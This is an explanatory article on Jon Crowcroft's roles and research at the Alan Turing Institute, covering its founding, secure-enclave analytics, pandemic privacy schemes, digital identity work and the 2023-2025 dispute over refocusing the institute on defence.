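# Jon Crowcroft at the Alan Turing Institute: his work there and his views on how a national AI institute should be run

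## The founding of the institute and Crowcroft's years as programme chair, 2014 to 2018

The Alan Turing Institute, or "the Turing", is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It opened in 2015 as a joint venture of five universities and a public research council, and is based in the British Library in London. Jon Crowcroft, a professor at Cambridge, has worked with it since the planning stage in 2014. His field is the internet and distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network. His University of Cambridge web page lists his main interests as multicast routing (sending one stream of data to many receivers), traffic management and communication protocols. In *Ten Years of Turing*, the slides for a December talk, Crowcroft (2025) counted 60 PhD students he had supervised. Some worked on AI, but most worked on making computer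 systems faster, more reliable, more secure or cheaper.

### From a letter to an institute

The idea for the institute came from the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the prime minister on science. In *The Age of Algorithms*, a letter dated 7 June 2013, the council's co-chairs, Mark Walport and Nancy Rothwell, made six recommendations. Five dealt with skills: better-trained computing teachers, more logic and statistics in post-16 mathematics, a computer literacy campaign like the BBC's in the 1980s, new university courses in data science, and a check after three years on whether universities and business had responded. The sixth was for the government to create a national centre for research on algorithms and for putting data science to use. They wrote that the centre "could fittingly be named" after Alan Turing.

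Walport and Rothwell wanted this centre to do its own research, advise policy makers, bring academics and company researchers together on the same problems, draw leading people to Britain and train senior managers. They asked for a single centre because it would set "a visible lead".

Officials in the Government Office for Science turned the recommendation into a budget bid, according to the government's later account, *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026). George Osborne, then chancellor, announced £42 million over five years for the institute in the March 2014 Budget (*Plans for world class research centre in the UK*, 2014). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of British university research in computing, then looked for universities to run the institute. It expected each one that joined to contribute £5 million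 over five years.

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Sheffield, went to EPSRC's open meeting about the plan in 2014 and disliked the repeated talk of "critical mass". EPSRC seemed sure to insist on one location. Lawrence thought that data science, unlike particle physics, needed no large machine that had to be built in one place, and that the interesting thing about modern data was how widely they were scattered. British machine learning had grown strong over twenty years in separate groups at Cambridge, Edinburgh, UCL and Oxford, and he thought the spread made it robust. Few people know what the methods can and cannot do, and colleagues all over a university need a little of their time. Lawrence spent much of his own time giving such advice, which is harder to do when the experts are gathered in one building. He thought a lung was a better comparison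 than a critical mass, because a lung works by having a large surface for its volume. He also worried that a flagship institute would starve the groups that already existed.

The founders turned out to be Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick. Lawrence welcomed the news in May 2015: these were his four groups plus a leading statistics department, and he would have picked the same five. That settled his doubts about who should be in. It did little for the argument about surface area, and he still wondered how the five would bring in everybody else. (Crowcroft, in his 2025 retrospective, also listed the London base among the things to do differently.)

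International peer reviewers had chosen the founding universities, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute* (2015), and EPSRC joined as a sixth partner. By then the budget was £77 million. If each university paid its £5 million, their contributions and the public grant came to £67 million, so about £10 million came from elsewhere. Andrew Blake, then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, became the first director.

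Eight more universities soon joined, including Manchester and Leeds, and the institute added artificial intelligence to its remit in 2017 on the government's recommendation, according to the University of Manchester's *The Alan Turing Institute*. By May 2018 the institute had 13 member universities, according to a colleague of Crowcroft's at the University of Cambridge (2018).

### How the institute works

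Most of the Turing's senior researchers have a job elsewhere. A Turing Fellow is usually an academic who stays employed by their university and comes to the institute on a part-time secondment or as a visitor. Crowcroft described his own position this way in the Alan Turing Institute's *5 years of being at the Turing* (2021). Alan Wilson, then the chief executive, gave staff figures in *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*, a presentation at the University of Exeter in early 2018. He counted 145 Turing Fellows, 19 research fellows, 64 PhD students, more than 50 visiting researchers and 13 software engineers and data scientists. Another 50 people ran the business side.

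Wilson offered fellows help from the engineers, computing time, small sums to start projects or hold workshops, and contact with companies and government departments. One slide quoted Crowcroft as saying that at the Turing he was "guaranteed to meet interesting researchers" whom he would not readily come across at his own university. Wilson was pitching to a university that was about to take part, so a favourable quote was to be expected, but Crowcroft has continued to praise the institute for bringing people together. His list of what he thought it had done very well by 2025 begins with "Convene, Convene, Convene".

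EPSRC pays the institute a core grant, and partners in industry and government pay for programmes that interest them. The independent panel that carried out a five-yearly review of the institute for EPSRC (2024) during 2023 put the core grant at £15 million a year over the two preceding years, and expected the institute to raise a good deal more from other sources. Partners' funding often comes with a problem to work on, and sometimes with data that academics could not otherwise see. In *Working at and with The Turing Institute*, a talk to researchers at Bristol, Crowcroft (2020) said that the interesting data were the key thing the partners brought.

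The Data Study Group is the shortest form of that exchange, and it lasts one working week:

- On the first day the outside partners present their problems. The researchers split into groups, one for each problem, and discuss ways of tackling it.
- From the second day to the fourth, each group builds and tests models, with someone from the partner on hand to answer questions.
- On the fifth day the groups present how far they got and what they would try next. A written report follows, and now and then a longer collaboration.

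Wilson's presentation included a tribute from an employee of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, who took part in a group in May 2017 and ranked the week among the best experiences in eight years of working with outside suppliers. The institute chose this testimonial itself, but the format has obvious appeal for both sides, since the partner learns within a week whether its data can answer its question, and a researcher risks a week instead of a three-year grant. By 2019 the institute had added a two-week version for theorists, on subjects such as the theory of deep learning.

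### The programme committee and the engineers

Crowcroft first heard of the planned institute by email in July 2014. *Jon's talks (by academic year)*, his own list at the University of Cambridge, lists three talks at the Turing between 9 and 18 December 2015, on data centres, the economics of peer-to-peer systems, and networks. He then became chair of the programme committee, which shaped the institute's research before it had a science executive.

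Crowcroft's CV at the University of Cambridge lists him as programme chair from 2016 to 2018 and then as "researcher-at-large", and he used the same dates in the abstract of a 2019 talk. *Jonathan Crowcroft*, a biography from the conference organiser CogX, lists him as programme chair "since 2016" with no end date, probably because CogX kept a paragraph written while he still held the post. As researcher-at-large, a title he explained with "think, Paddington Bear", he worked across several programmes without heading one. After that he lists a third role, adviser to the executive, with no date. His current page at the University of Cambridge still describes him as researcher-at-large.

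Crowcroft recalls that before the institute opened, and before he became programme chair, the founders held many meetings to get to know one another and find out what skills they had between them. He adds that they also met because meetings look like work to funders. Partners supplied datasets along with their problems, but he writes that most "held back some areas", and gives Cambridge and health as an example. It is unclear from his short note whether he means areas of data or whole fields of research.

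Beside the words "data wranglers" he wrote "90% effort", with an arrow to "early ideas for REG". REG is the Research Engineering Group, the institute's team of software engineers and data scientists. He seems to have meant that about nine tenths of the work in a data science project is finding the data, cleaning them and making their formats consistent before anyone fits a model, and that this persuaded the planners to hire people to do it. The figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but people who have worked with hospital or bank records will recognise the complaint. Fellows on part-time secondment were unlikely to do that work.

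The group criticised several kinds of academic software in the Alan Turing Institute's *Research Engineering at Alan Turing* (2018). "PhDware" is code that a student writes without checking whether anyone has done it before, runs until it produces a figure, and throws away. "Labware" does excellent science today, but only one exceptionally talented person understands it and nobody can add to it. Code that its author has tuned to run 5% faster on a particular supercomputer tends to end up unreadable. The engineers wanted code that would remain in use after its grant ended, that a stranger could use, and whose correctness was judged by more than "the graph looks about right".

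Crowcroft calls the creation of this group an innovation, which is only partly fair because the Turing was joining a movement already under way. According to the engineers' own history, there were groups of research software engineers at Manchester in 2014 and at Southampton and Cambridge in 2015, and their first conference, in September 2016, drew 202 people from 14 countries. The Turing could add a team that moved between subjects and universities. In the Society of Research Software Engineering's interview *Martin Stoffel*, Stoffel, a member of the group, says that engineers can usually join a project that appeals to them, whatever their past experience. The drawback for engineers who still feel like researchers is that universities or government have mostly worked out the project before they arrive. The team was also small, with 13 people to 145 fellows in early 2018, or about one engineer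 for every eleven fellows.

### What he read

Crowcroft also had to learn the subject. He drew up a reading list for his first year because, in his words, "I knew nearly zero about AI". The list, still on his University of Cambridge pages, has 51 entries. He evidently kept adding to it after that year, since many entries date from 2017 and one is from a 2018 conference.

The list opens with five general items, including the statistician David Donoho's essay on fifty years of data science, two reports involving the Royal Society and an article by David Patterson on how to build a bad research centre. Twelve entries on data science and statistical techniques follow. Most of these address systems research problems, such as how to spread the training of a model over many machines, process graphs too big for one computer, or find patterns in data that arrive as a stream. Another twelve cover social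 data, language and fairness, on subjects ranging from political diversity on Twitter to Uber's effect on the taxi trade. The largest group, with sixteen entries, covers privacy, safety and security. It includes data safe havens (locked-down computing environments for sensitive records), pacemakers that attackers could tamper with, and three papers on secure enclaves, the parts of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system. Two titles in the list are clearly about deep neural networks, and a third describes Google's chip for running them.

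Crowcroft read remarkably little about neural networks for a man teaching himself AI in the years when they were taking over the field. Part of the reason must be habit, since he read from what he knew towards what he did not. He also gave neural networks no special place in his view of data science. On a page of project ideas at the University of Cambridge, he described the institute's mission as "a unified approach to evidence based modeling". In his account, data scientists look for general kinds of model that fit many sorts of evidence, much as physicists look for laws such as Newton's or Maxwell's. Once you have a specific model, he wrote, "you have an engineering problem". He mentioned neural nets in passing, in a list with graph theory, Bayesian inference, clustering and many others.

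The engineering interested him at least as much. Cloud computing at the time worked well for jobs that could be split into independent pieces but badly for models whose parts depend on one another. He wanted systems that could handle such models and that statisticians could use without becoming experts in cloud computing. He also had ideas for engineering projects. One was a phone app that would recognise the mosquito that carries Zika from the sound of its wings, log encounters between mosquitoes and people, and use those records to work out how the disease spreads. Another would use control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, to keep many machines in step while they train one neural network.

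### Mapping the institute's own research

The institute's researchers mostly work for other organisations, which makes it hard to keep track of what the institute does. In the abstract of his 2019 talk, Crowcroft listed 13 universities, 10 strategic programmes and partners (the NHS, HSBC and Intel among them), and around 300 researchers at any one time. His solution was to map the institute "by using machine learning on ourselves". His slides for the talk, *Systems Challenges for Data Science at the ATI* (Crowcroft, 2019), list three methods for doing this, each more automatic than the one before.

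For the first method, people read researchers' expressions of interest and sorted them by hand into eight challenges and ten programmes. The eight challenges, such as "revolutionise healthcare" and "foster government innovation", already appear in Wilson's presentation of early 2018, so much of the map dates from Crowcroft's time as chair. The computer-assisted methods may have come later.

The second method used topic models, programs that sort documents by the words in them. Crowcroft's sources were researchers' biographies, project descriptions and papers. The institute published the code for the part that dealt with papers as *Identify topics researched at the Alan Turing Institute*, and the procedure runs as follows:

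1. Someone looks up each Turing Fellow by hand in Microsoft's database of academic papers and notes their identity number, so that two people with the same name do not get mixed up.
2. A program fetches the list of each fellow's publications and downloads up to 50 articles from 2012 onwards, wherever a free copy exists.
3. Other programs turn the PDFs into plain text and clean it.
4. An algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) looks for topics in the whole collection. The institute's run produced 25.
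5. A chart displays how much of each fellow's work falls under each topic.

LDA represents a topic as a list of words with a frequency for each, and a document as a mixture of topics. A word's expected frequency in a document is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's share of the document multiplied by the word's frequency in that topic. The algorithm is given only the documents and searches for the topics and shares that fit them best.

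In an invented example with two topics, "packet" makes up 5% of the words in topic A and none in topic B, while "patient" makes up 6% of the words in topic B and none in topic A. A fellow's paper on wireless sensors in hospitals is 3.5% "packet" and 1.8% "patient". A mixture of 70% A and 30% B fits exactly, since 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the fellow's two other papers are 90% A and 20% A, the average over all three is 60% A and 40% B, and the chart would show a networking researcher who also does a lot of work in medicine. A real run involves thousands of words at once, and the topics must be inferred too. They have no names, so a person must look at "packet, router, congestion" and write "networking".

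People also had a say in the result. Beside the topic models, Crowcroft listed "crowd sourcing/democratic say" and the knowledge of the "PC" (presumably the programme committee) and of the staff who dealt with the universities. For the third method, counting publications and citations, his 2019 slides only point to *A Bibliometric Analysis of Publications in Computer Networking Research* (2019), which ranks institutions by output and authors by citations, and finds clusters of connected researchers, in the literature on computer networks. It shows what one could do with the Turing's papers but contains no results about the Turing.

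The map's topics fed the research areas on the institute's website, where outsiders could look for the right person. The map also let the people in charge see how the work was changing. By June 2020 Crowcroft could describe the institute as eight challenges, seven core capabilities and 17 interest groups. "Machine learning and artificial intelligence" was one of the seven capabilities, alongside system architecture and the ethics of data science.

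The topic map is weaker evidence of what the institute had achieved. The cap of 50 articles leaves out some work by the most prolific fellows, and the need for a free copy favours fields that publish openly. A bigger problem is that the papers go back to 2012, three years before the Turing opened, so the map includes some research that the fellows had already done at their own universities.

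## His research at the institute on secure computing, sensitive data and digital identity

In a June 2020 talk to researchers at Bristol, Crowcroft described two of his projects at the Turing. One, called Maru, was on analysing confidential data in the cloud, and the other was on national digital identity systems. During the pandemic, he also co-wrote papers on contact tracing and antibody certificates.

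His part in the institute's wider programmes is much less clear. In his 2025 retrospective slides, Crowcroft gives three examples of programmes he worked in as researcher-at-large: Tools, Practices and Systems; AI for Science and Government; and AI for Data Analytics. He does not say what he did in them, though in an earlier version of the slides he calls the creation of Tools, Practices and Systems an innovation.

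### Maru and secure enclaves

The problem behind Maru came from the institute's partners. NHS Scotland and the bank HSBC had data in private data centres. In *Future Safe Havens*, a set of slides at the University of Cambridge, Crowcroft listed lower costs, faster analysis and access for more researchers as the attractions of a public cloud. However, a public cloud runs on somebody else's computers. Data can be encrypted in storage or while crossing a network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt it in memory before calculating with it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it.

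In *Maru*, a talk at the Turing, Pietzuch (2017) described the protection in cloud computing as one-way. Cloud companies put customers in separate virtual machines, which shield the company from its customers and the customers from one another, but nothing shields a customer from the company, a dishonest employee or an attacker who has taken over the operating system.

The institute's defence and security programme funded Maru. The main partners were Intel and Imperial College London, where Peter Pietzuch's group worked. Slides from November 2017 at the University of Cambridge (2017) also list Microsoft, the software company Docker and the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Imperial was not yet a Turing university, and Crowcroft considered the collaboration a good example of the institute's ability to bring people together. The customer was the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's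 authority on computer security, which Crowcroft said had used the project's code, or at least tested it. In a lecture that the University of Oxford (2018) transcribed, he credited Pietzuch's group and people in Cambridge for the work, rather than presenting it as mainly his own.

Maru relied on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature Intel added to its processors in 2015. SGX lets a program set up an enclave, a region of memory that only the code inside it can read. The processor encrypts the enclave's contents before sending them to the memory chips and decrypts them when they return. The operating system and the cloud company's staff have access only to encrypted data.

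A distant customer also needs to know that the right program is in the enclave. Kelbert, Pietzuch and Crowcroft (2017), in *Maru*, slides for a project meeting, explain the check, which is called remote attestation:

1. The customer sends the program to the cloud machine without any secrets in it.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates a fingerprint (a SHA-256 hash) from its contents, page by page.
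3. A special enclave supplied by Intel verifies the fingerprint and signs it, using a key that Intel issues only to genuine processors.
4. The customer confirms the signature with Intel's online service and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they meant to run.
5. If the two match, the customer sends the secrets, such as the keys that decrypt the data.

In one example, someone adds a line of code that copies each answer out of the enclave before it is encrypted. That changes the fingerprint, so the customer never sends the keys. But the check won't catch a bug in the customer's own program. It also mostly shifts the customer's trust to Intel, which has to make sound chips and vouch for them.

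Size was a harder engineering problem. The team wanted to run people's existing jobs unchanged on Spark, a popular system for spreading data analysis over many machines. (An earlier system, VC3, required users to rewrite their jobs.) An enclave had about 80 megabytes to spare and an ordinary Spark worker takes about 320, so the team split Spark in two. The outer part fetches encrypted data and manages the job. When a job needs to process the decrypted data, for instance to count the words in a document, the outer part passes the encrypted data and the user's instructions into the enclave, which decrypts the data, counts the words and encrypts the result. The team reduced the inner part from 94 megabytes to 50, which just about fitted alongside the 26 needed for a cut-down version of Linux.

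Crowcroft reported in *Squeezing sparks out of sgx*, the abstract for a talk in Berlin in December 2019, that Spark now ran inside SGX after a couple of years' work.

By then, the hardware they relied on had proved vulnerable. In January 2018, researchers had published two flaws in modern processors, Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. An attacker can detect those traces by timing how long it takes to read different addresses, and use them to work out secret data. SGX encrypts data that leave the processor, but data in the cache are unencrypted. Two months before the flaws became public, Kelbert and colleagues had mentioned that data in the cache were unencrypted and that such "side-channel"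 attacks were possible.

In his abstract, Crowcroft concedes that the flaws may have "partially undermined" some of the work. By June 2020 he was calling Maru an intellectual success and a "partial failure", and he said so again in his 2021 slides for the Alan Turing Institute. That seems fair. Splitting Spark worked, and the idea doesn't depend on Intel, but Maru was meant to keep data from whoever runs the machine, and that person is best placed to exploit such flaws. He also claimed some influence on later work with ARM and RISC-V processors, which support enclaves differently.

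Kim, Hur and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Data Analytics in Apache Spark with Fine-grained Policy Enforcement* that malicious users and cloud managers could still easily leak data from Spark. They too used isolated execution to address this.

### Safe havens and DECOVID

While an enclave protects data from the people who run the computer, a data safe haven mainly controls the people who analyse the data. Researchers work inside a closed system instead of taking a copy home. Typically the data's owner has to approve the project and what goes into it, and a reviewer checks each table or chart before release in case it could identify a patient. Operators often grade projects into tiers by sensitivity. Work on published data needs hardly any restrictions, while researchers using identifiable medical records may lose internet access and the ability to copy and paste. Practice varies a good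 deal, and DARE UK, a programme for research with sensitive data, notes in *Sprint Exemplar Projects* that operators have few common standards and end up duplicating one another's work.

Crowcroft says that Maru influenced the design of the Turing's safe haven, which the institute used for DECOVID, a pandemic project on hospital data. He makes the claim in a single line on a slide and does not explain it. Maru may have influenced which threats the design considered. The rules of a safe haven in a public cloud bind the researchers but not the company that owns the machines, and Maru was meant to close that gap. His identity project also did some work on secure analysis for DECOVID, and he later listed advice on designing safe havens among the institute's highlights.

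Other people have since combined the two ideas. TREEHOOSE, a DARE UK project, set out to add enclaves to a safe haven that held anonymised patient data in a public cloud. The Turing leads another, TRUSTEE, with University College London and UK Biobank. According to DARE UK's *Next-Gen Catalysts*, TRUSTEE has £319,731 and twelve months to demonstrate secure analysis in enclaves and write guidance on governing them. Its principal investigator is Martin O'Reilly of the Turing.

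### Two papers from the pandemic

In spring 2020, Crowcroft and his colleagues diverted part of the new identity project to work on the pandemic. He wrote the contact-tracing paper with James Bell, David Butler and Chris Hicks, and the paper on antibody certificates with Hicks, Butler and Carsten Maple, a security researcher at Warwick.

In *TraceSecure*, Bell, Butler and colleagues (2020) started from Singapore's app, which made phones swap random codes over Bluetooth when they came close. Anyone who tested positive was legally required to hand over the codes they had collected, and the government could match these to phone numbers and call the contacts. Healthy users had a fair amount of privacy, but the government learned who an infected person had met. Bell and colleagues wanted to warn the contacts without giving any one organisation a list of them.

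Their first design splits the job among the government, a health service and a messenger, which must not pool their information. Suppose Alice has been near Bob, who later tests positive.

1. When Alice installs the app, it creates a secret seed, encrypts it so that only the government can read it, and sends it through the messenger, which replaces her name with a pseudonym. The government now has the seed but not her name. The messenger has her name but not the seed.
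2. Her phone uses the seed to generate a new code every half hour or so and broadcasts it. Bob's phone keeps each code that it hears for 14 days.
3. After Bob's diagnosis, the health service forwards his encrypted list of codes to the government without his name. Since the list has to go through the health service, nobody can cause a panic by inventing a diagnosis.
4. The government matches the codes to pseudonyms and sends each contact a scrambled warning through the messenger.
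5. It also sends everyone dummy messages at random times, so that the messenger can't tell who has received a real one.

If the messenger and the health service broke the rules and compared timings, they might work out whom Bob had met. Even if all three colluded, they would learn no more than Singapore's government did from its app.

The second design hides from the government who is infected, and does so with some neat arithmetic. Phones exchange a secret number from 0 to 15 along with each code. Every day, each user uploads their codes with a number beside each. Infected people upload the true secret and healthy people upload a different number. Alice encrypts the secrets she has received, using a scheme in which the government can subtract encrypted numbers without reading them, and sends them in. The government computes

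r × (secret that Alice received − number that her contact uploaded)

where r is not zero, and returns the result still encrypted. If Bob's secret was 11 and he is healthy, he might upload 4, and Alice decrypts 7r. If he is infected he uploads 11, and Alice gets zero. The government can't read the encrypted copy of the secret that Alice sends in, so it doesn't know whether the number Bob uploaded is the true one.

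The drawback is that everybody, healthy or not, uploads their contacts, so the government can map who met whom under pseudonyms. Bell and colleagues thought this map could help measure the effect of social distancing. They made the strong assumption that the government could not, or would not try to, identify the people behind the pseudonyms. They acknowledged that DP3T, a rival proposal with no central collection of contacts, protected users against a more hostile state, but objected that it published infected users' codes, which let people discover which of their contacts had the virus.

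*SecureABC* (Hicks, Butler and colleagues, 2020) dealt with a more contentious idea, a certificate that a person has antibodies to the virus. In this scheme, a healthcare provider signs a QR code containing the holder's name and photograph, an expiry date and a random certificate number. A shop or railway scans the code, checks the signature, compares the photograph with the person and confirms the number is not on a list of cancelled certificates. As with a driving licence, the issuer doesn't find out where the holder shows the certificate.

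The phone version adds protection against what they call the "bully on the bus", a stranger who demands to see a certificate. The other party must first present a key signed by the government, and the holder's phone then encrypts the certificate so that only that party can read it. A paper certificate protects its holder from such a stranger only if the stranger can't scan a QR code. Neither version stops businesses from recognising a returning customer or sharing information about customers with each other.

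Cryptography could not show whether anyone should issue such certificates. Hicks and colleagues wanted the certificates used only where necessary and proportionate, and conceded that this probably ruled out the obvious use, barring people without one from public transport. They suggested giving preference to certificate holders when choosing who delivers food to vulnerable people.

They also designed a token to measure risk in a place without exposing individuals. Each token carries its holder's true risk status with probability (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise a status picked at random, where k is the number of possible statuses. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With two statuses and e^ε equal to 3, the probability is one half. If 30% of the tokens on a bus read "high risk", the random half accounts for 25 percentage points. The other 5 come from the truthful half, so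 about 10% of the passengers are really at high risk. The correction formula printed in the paper would give minus 40% here, because it subtracts 50 points where it should subtract 25. Any single token may be noise, so a conductor could not sensibly use it to turn a passenger away.

Crowcroft (2021) stayed cautious once vaccines arrived. In a February talk, *Trustworthy National Digital Identity Systems*, he said "no!" to vaccine passports, at least until people knew how long protection lasted, how well vaccines prevented transmission and what such passports meant for civil rights.

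### Trustworthy digital identity

The identity project started in April 2020 with £4.3 million from the Gates Foundation, according to the trade publication Identity Week. The World Bank estimates that about a billion people have no officially recognised identification, which makes it hard for them to get services or exercise their rights. Maple and Crowcroft led the project. Their partners included the World Bank and its identification programme ID4D, and MOSIP, which develops open-source software for national identity systems. The case studies were the Philippines, Rwanda, Tunisia and Nigeria. Crowcroft pointed out that the UK was not among them; he had earlier called it more challenging than many developing regions.

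The project distinguished "trustworthy" systems from "trusted" ones. Biometric Update's *Striving for a fairer, more inclusive world* explains that people may have to trust an identity system because they have no alternative, whereas a trustworthy system is designed to deserve that trust. Maple and two colleagues wrote the 2021 briefing on the concept, without Crowcroft. In *Trustworthiness*, Crowcroft (2024) listed five challenges: privacy, security, fairness, explainability and robustness. To measure such qualities, the project built an assessment tool with 381 metrics drawn from security standards, data protection law and other guidance. Staff from the World Bank and from Aadhaar, India's national identity system, reviewed it, and testing in individual countries was due in late 2024. Governments could use the tool to assess their own systems, but it will not help much where a government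 does not want its system assessed.

Trustchain, one of two prototypes that addressed narrower problems, is a way to verify the organisations that issue digital credentials. A hospital checking a doctor's licence can verify the General Medical Council's digital signature, but it must also know that the signature is the council's. In Trustchain the government vouches for the health department, which vouches for the council, and a decentralised network holds the record. The prototype used the Bitcoin network for reliable timestamps, which Crowcroft admitted "isn't good for optics". The obvious replacement, a ledger open only to approved members, would itself need a way to verify identities.

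The other prototype, SIMple ID, was for people with basic mobile phones. Crowcroft wrote the 2022 paper on it with Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis, according to dblp's list of his publications, *Jon Crowcroft*. Chip cards are expensive to issue and many people have no smartphone, but every phone has a SIM card, with secure hardware and its own cryptographic processor. SIMple ID uses the SIM to produce an identity code, which the phone displays as a QR code. Crowcroft described the SIM as an enclave, so SIMple ID applied the idea behind Maru to a far smaller and cheaper chip.

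Maple and Crowcroft also worked with Ayei Ibor, Mark Hooper and Gregory Epiphaniou on *Considerations for trustworthy cross-border interoperability of digital identity systems in developing countries*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2025. The paper is about what African countries would need to recognise one another's national identity systems. The five examined the European Union's eIDAS rules on electronic identification and Estonia's X-Road, a system for exchanging data between organisations, and proposed a way to work out the requirements for Africa.

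They concluded that systems that work together are essential for extending online public services across the continent and for checking people's identities smoothly. The obstacles they describe are institutions weak enough for politicians to misuse an identity system, citizens' low trust in their governments, dependence on particular suppliers, incompatible technology and unclear law on sharing data. An earlier preprint, *Trustworthy Cross-Border Interoperable Identity System for Developing Countries* (2023), which Crowcroft did not co-write, also lists mistrust between African states as an obstacle. It divides the requirements for such a system into six processes, including creating an identity, proving it and managing the credential over its lifetime. Copying the European arrangements would be difficult because eIDAS is a law that binds every EU member, and African countries would first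 have to agree on an equivalent.

The Gates Foundation renewed its support in 2024 with another $4 million over three years, bringing the total to about $9 million. The new phase covers digital public infrastructure more generally, including safer data sharing and trust between countries' identity systems. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that it also includes an observatory to monitor vulnerability databases, professional forums and the dark web for threats to national identity systems. By then, according to the same report, Crowcroft was special adviser to the institute's executive. In December 2025 he said his next work for the foundation would be on the trustworthiness of AI for Africa.

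## The dispute over turning the institute towards defence, 2023 to 2025

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, politicians were asking why the national institute for AI had not foreseen it. This began the dispute that Crowcroft joined two years later, in July 2025, which was not initially about defence.

### The charge that it missed language models

In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote in *A New National Purpose*, a joint report on AI policy, that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" (Blair and Hague, 2023). Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Blair and Hague complained that the government's advisers had noticed neither the models nor the design until ChatGPT was headline news, and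 that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, Cambridge and the government barely mentioned the models. They did not accept that a lack of money was the whole explanation, because Mila in Montreal and the open-source group EleutherAI had made a lot of progress on fairly small budgets.

In the best-known early attack on the Turing, they proposed closing the institute's AI work and leaving it with digital twins, which are computer models that track a real object such as a bridge or an engine. The money would go to a new safety laboratory rather than a military one, provisionally called Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and work out how to control it.

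Adrian Smith, then the institute's director, told Times Higher Education that the comments about the Turing were "ill-informed" and that Blair and Hague's team had not consulted widely. He pointed to the institute's work with industry and the public sector and its ability to bring together experts from across the country. He also asked the government for significant investment in AI research. These points did not address the criticism about language models.

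Smith had launched the Alan Turing Institute's new strategy, *Turing 2.0* (2023), three months before the attack. It cut the eight challenges on Crowcroft's map to three: health, defence and security, and the environment. It has one short paragraph on language models, including their ability to write poetry and code, and mentions ChatGPT again in a passage on jobs. That is little coverage for a national AI institute four months after ChatGPT appeared.

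Senior researchers at the institute replied that language models had taken the whole world by surprise. Alex Chalmers (2025) disputed this in *How not to build an AI Institute*, an essay from the spring of 2025. National newspapers had covered GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2019, and a widely read annual survey of the field discussed language models the same year. Chalmers blamed the universities, whose senior computer scientists were strong in methods based on logic or probability. Many of them doubted that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. Crowcroft's reading list included little on neural networks, which fits that description, although he never claimed to be an authority on AI.

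### The cuts and the minister's letter

Jean Innes, who became chief executive in 2023, wanted the institute to work on far fewer problems. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 projects, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. In April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that it would take forward just 22 of 104 projects. By the autumn it had closed, completed or spun out 78, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, which was much closer to Girolami's figure than to the Financial Times's. At the end of 2024, 93 staff had already signed a letter saying that they had no confidence in the leadership.

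In early July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking that the institute prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (technology that Britain can build and run without depending on other countries). He also suggested new leaders with a background in the field. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reported that further government investment would depend on the institute delivering this vision. Kyle said that it should still get the money it needed for its reforms, but that the government might review its long-term funding, a £100 million grant over five years, the following year.

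According to *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025), Kyle offered in return that the government would place more defence and security staff in the institute, supply new research problems, and keep its defence and security research funding at the current level for three years.

Kyle's wording did not make clear how far he meant to go. Work at the "core" of an institute leaves room for other work, but he also wrote that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus, which leaves much less room for it.

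Computer Weekly presented the loss of 78 projects as a result of Kyle's letter, but Girolami had announced cuts on that scale three months before the letter.

### The case for defence

The government had reasons for the turn to defence beyond the institute's record. Prime minister Keir Starmer had just committed Britain to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government review wanted the armed forces to make more use of AI and autonomous machines. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that the country was in "an AI arms race" and needed to put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir supplies data software to the British armed forces, so Mosley had a commercial interest in the question.

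The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted to dismantle the institute and rebuild it with a new board and a chief executive who had defence experience. The think tank accused the Turing of spreading itself too thin and ignoring defence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025). The second accusation is wrong, because defence was one of the three challenges in the institute's 2023 strategy. The institute also had an AI centre for defence, another for cyber defence, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which studies policy.

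Chalmers made a better case, starting with how the universities ran the institute. The part-time fellows often came in for only a couple of days a week or less. One former employee called them "a set of sole traders" and said that, while some contributed, others treated the institute as "a fancy coffee room". In 2019 the five founding universities paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer members paid in £8 million and got back less than £4 million. Chalmers calls the founders' gain profit, which isn't quite right, because a university has to do research with a grant. But the founders did get more of the grant money than the newer members, and they also held most of the seats on the board.

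The defence and security programme, by contrast, had its own team and research agenda, and worked closely with industry and the intelligence agencies. Chalmers found people outside the institute who respected the programme, including a security researcher at Google DeepMind who called CETaS "the best bit of Turing". Chalmers's sources are mostly anonymous, and much of the defence work is secret, so outsiders can judge CETaS's published reports far more easily than the technical research.

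If Chalmers is right, the defence programme did well because it had its own team and customers who knew what they wanted, and a health programme set up the same way might do just as well. Telling the whole institute to work on defence changes the subject of the research but keeps the part-time fellows and the universities' seats on the board. Chalmers's suggestion, which differed from Kyle's, was to preserve CETaS, perhaps as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute, the government body set up in 2023 to work more closely with the leading AI companies.

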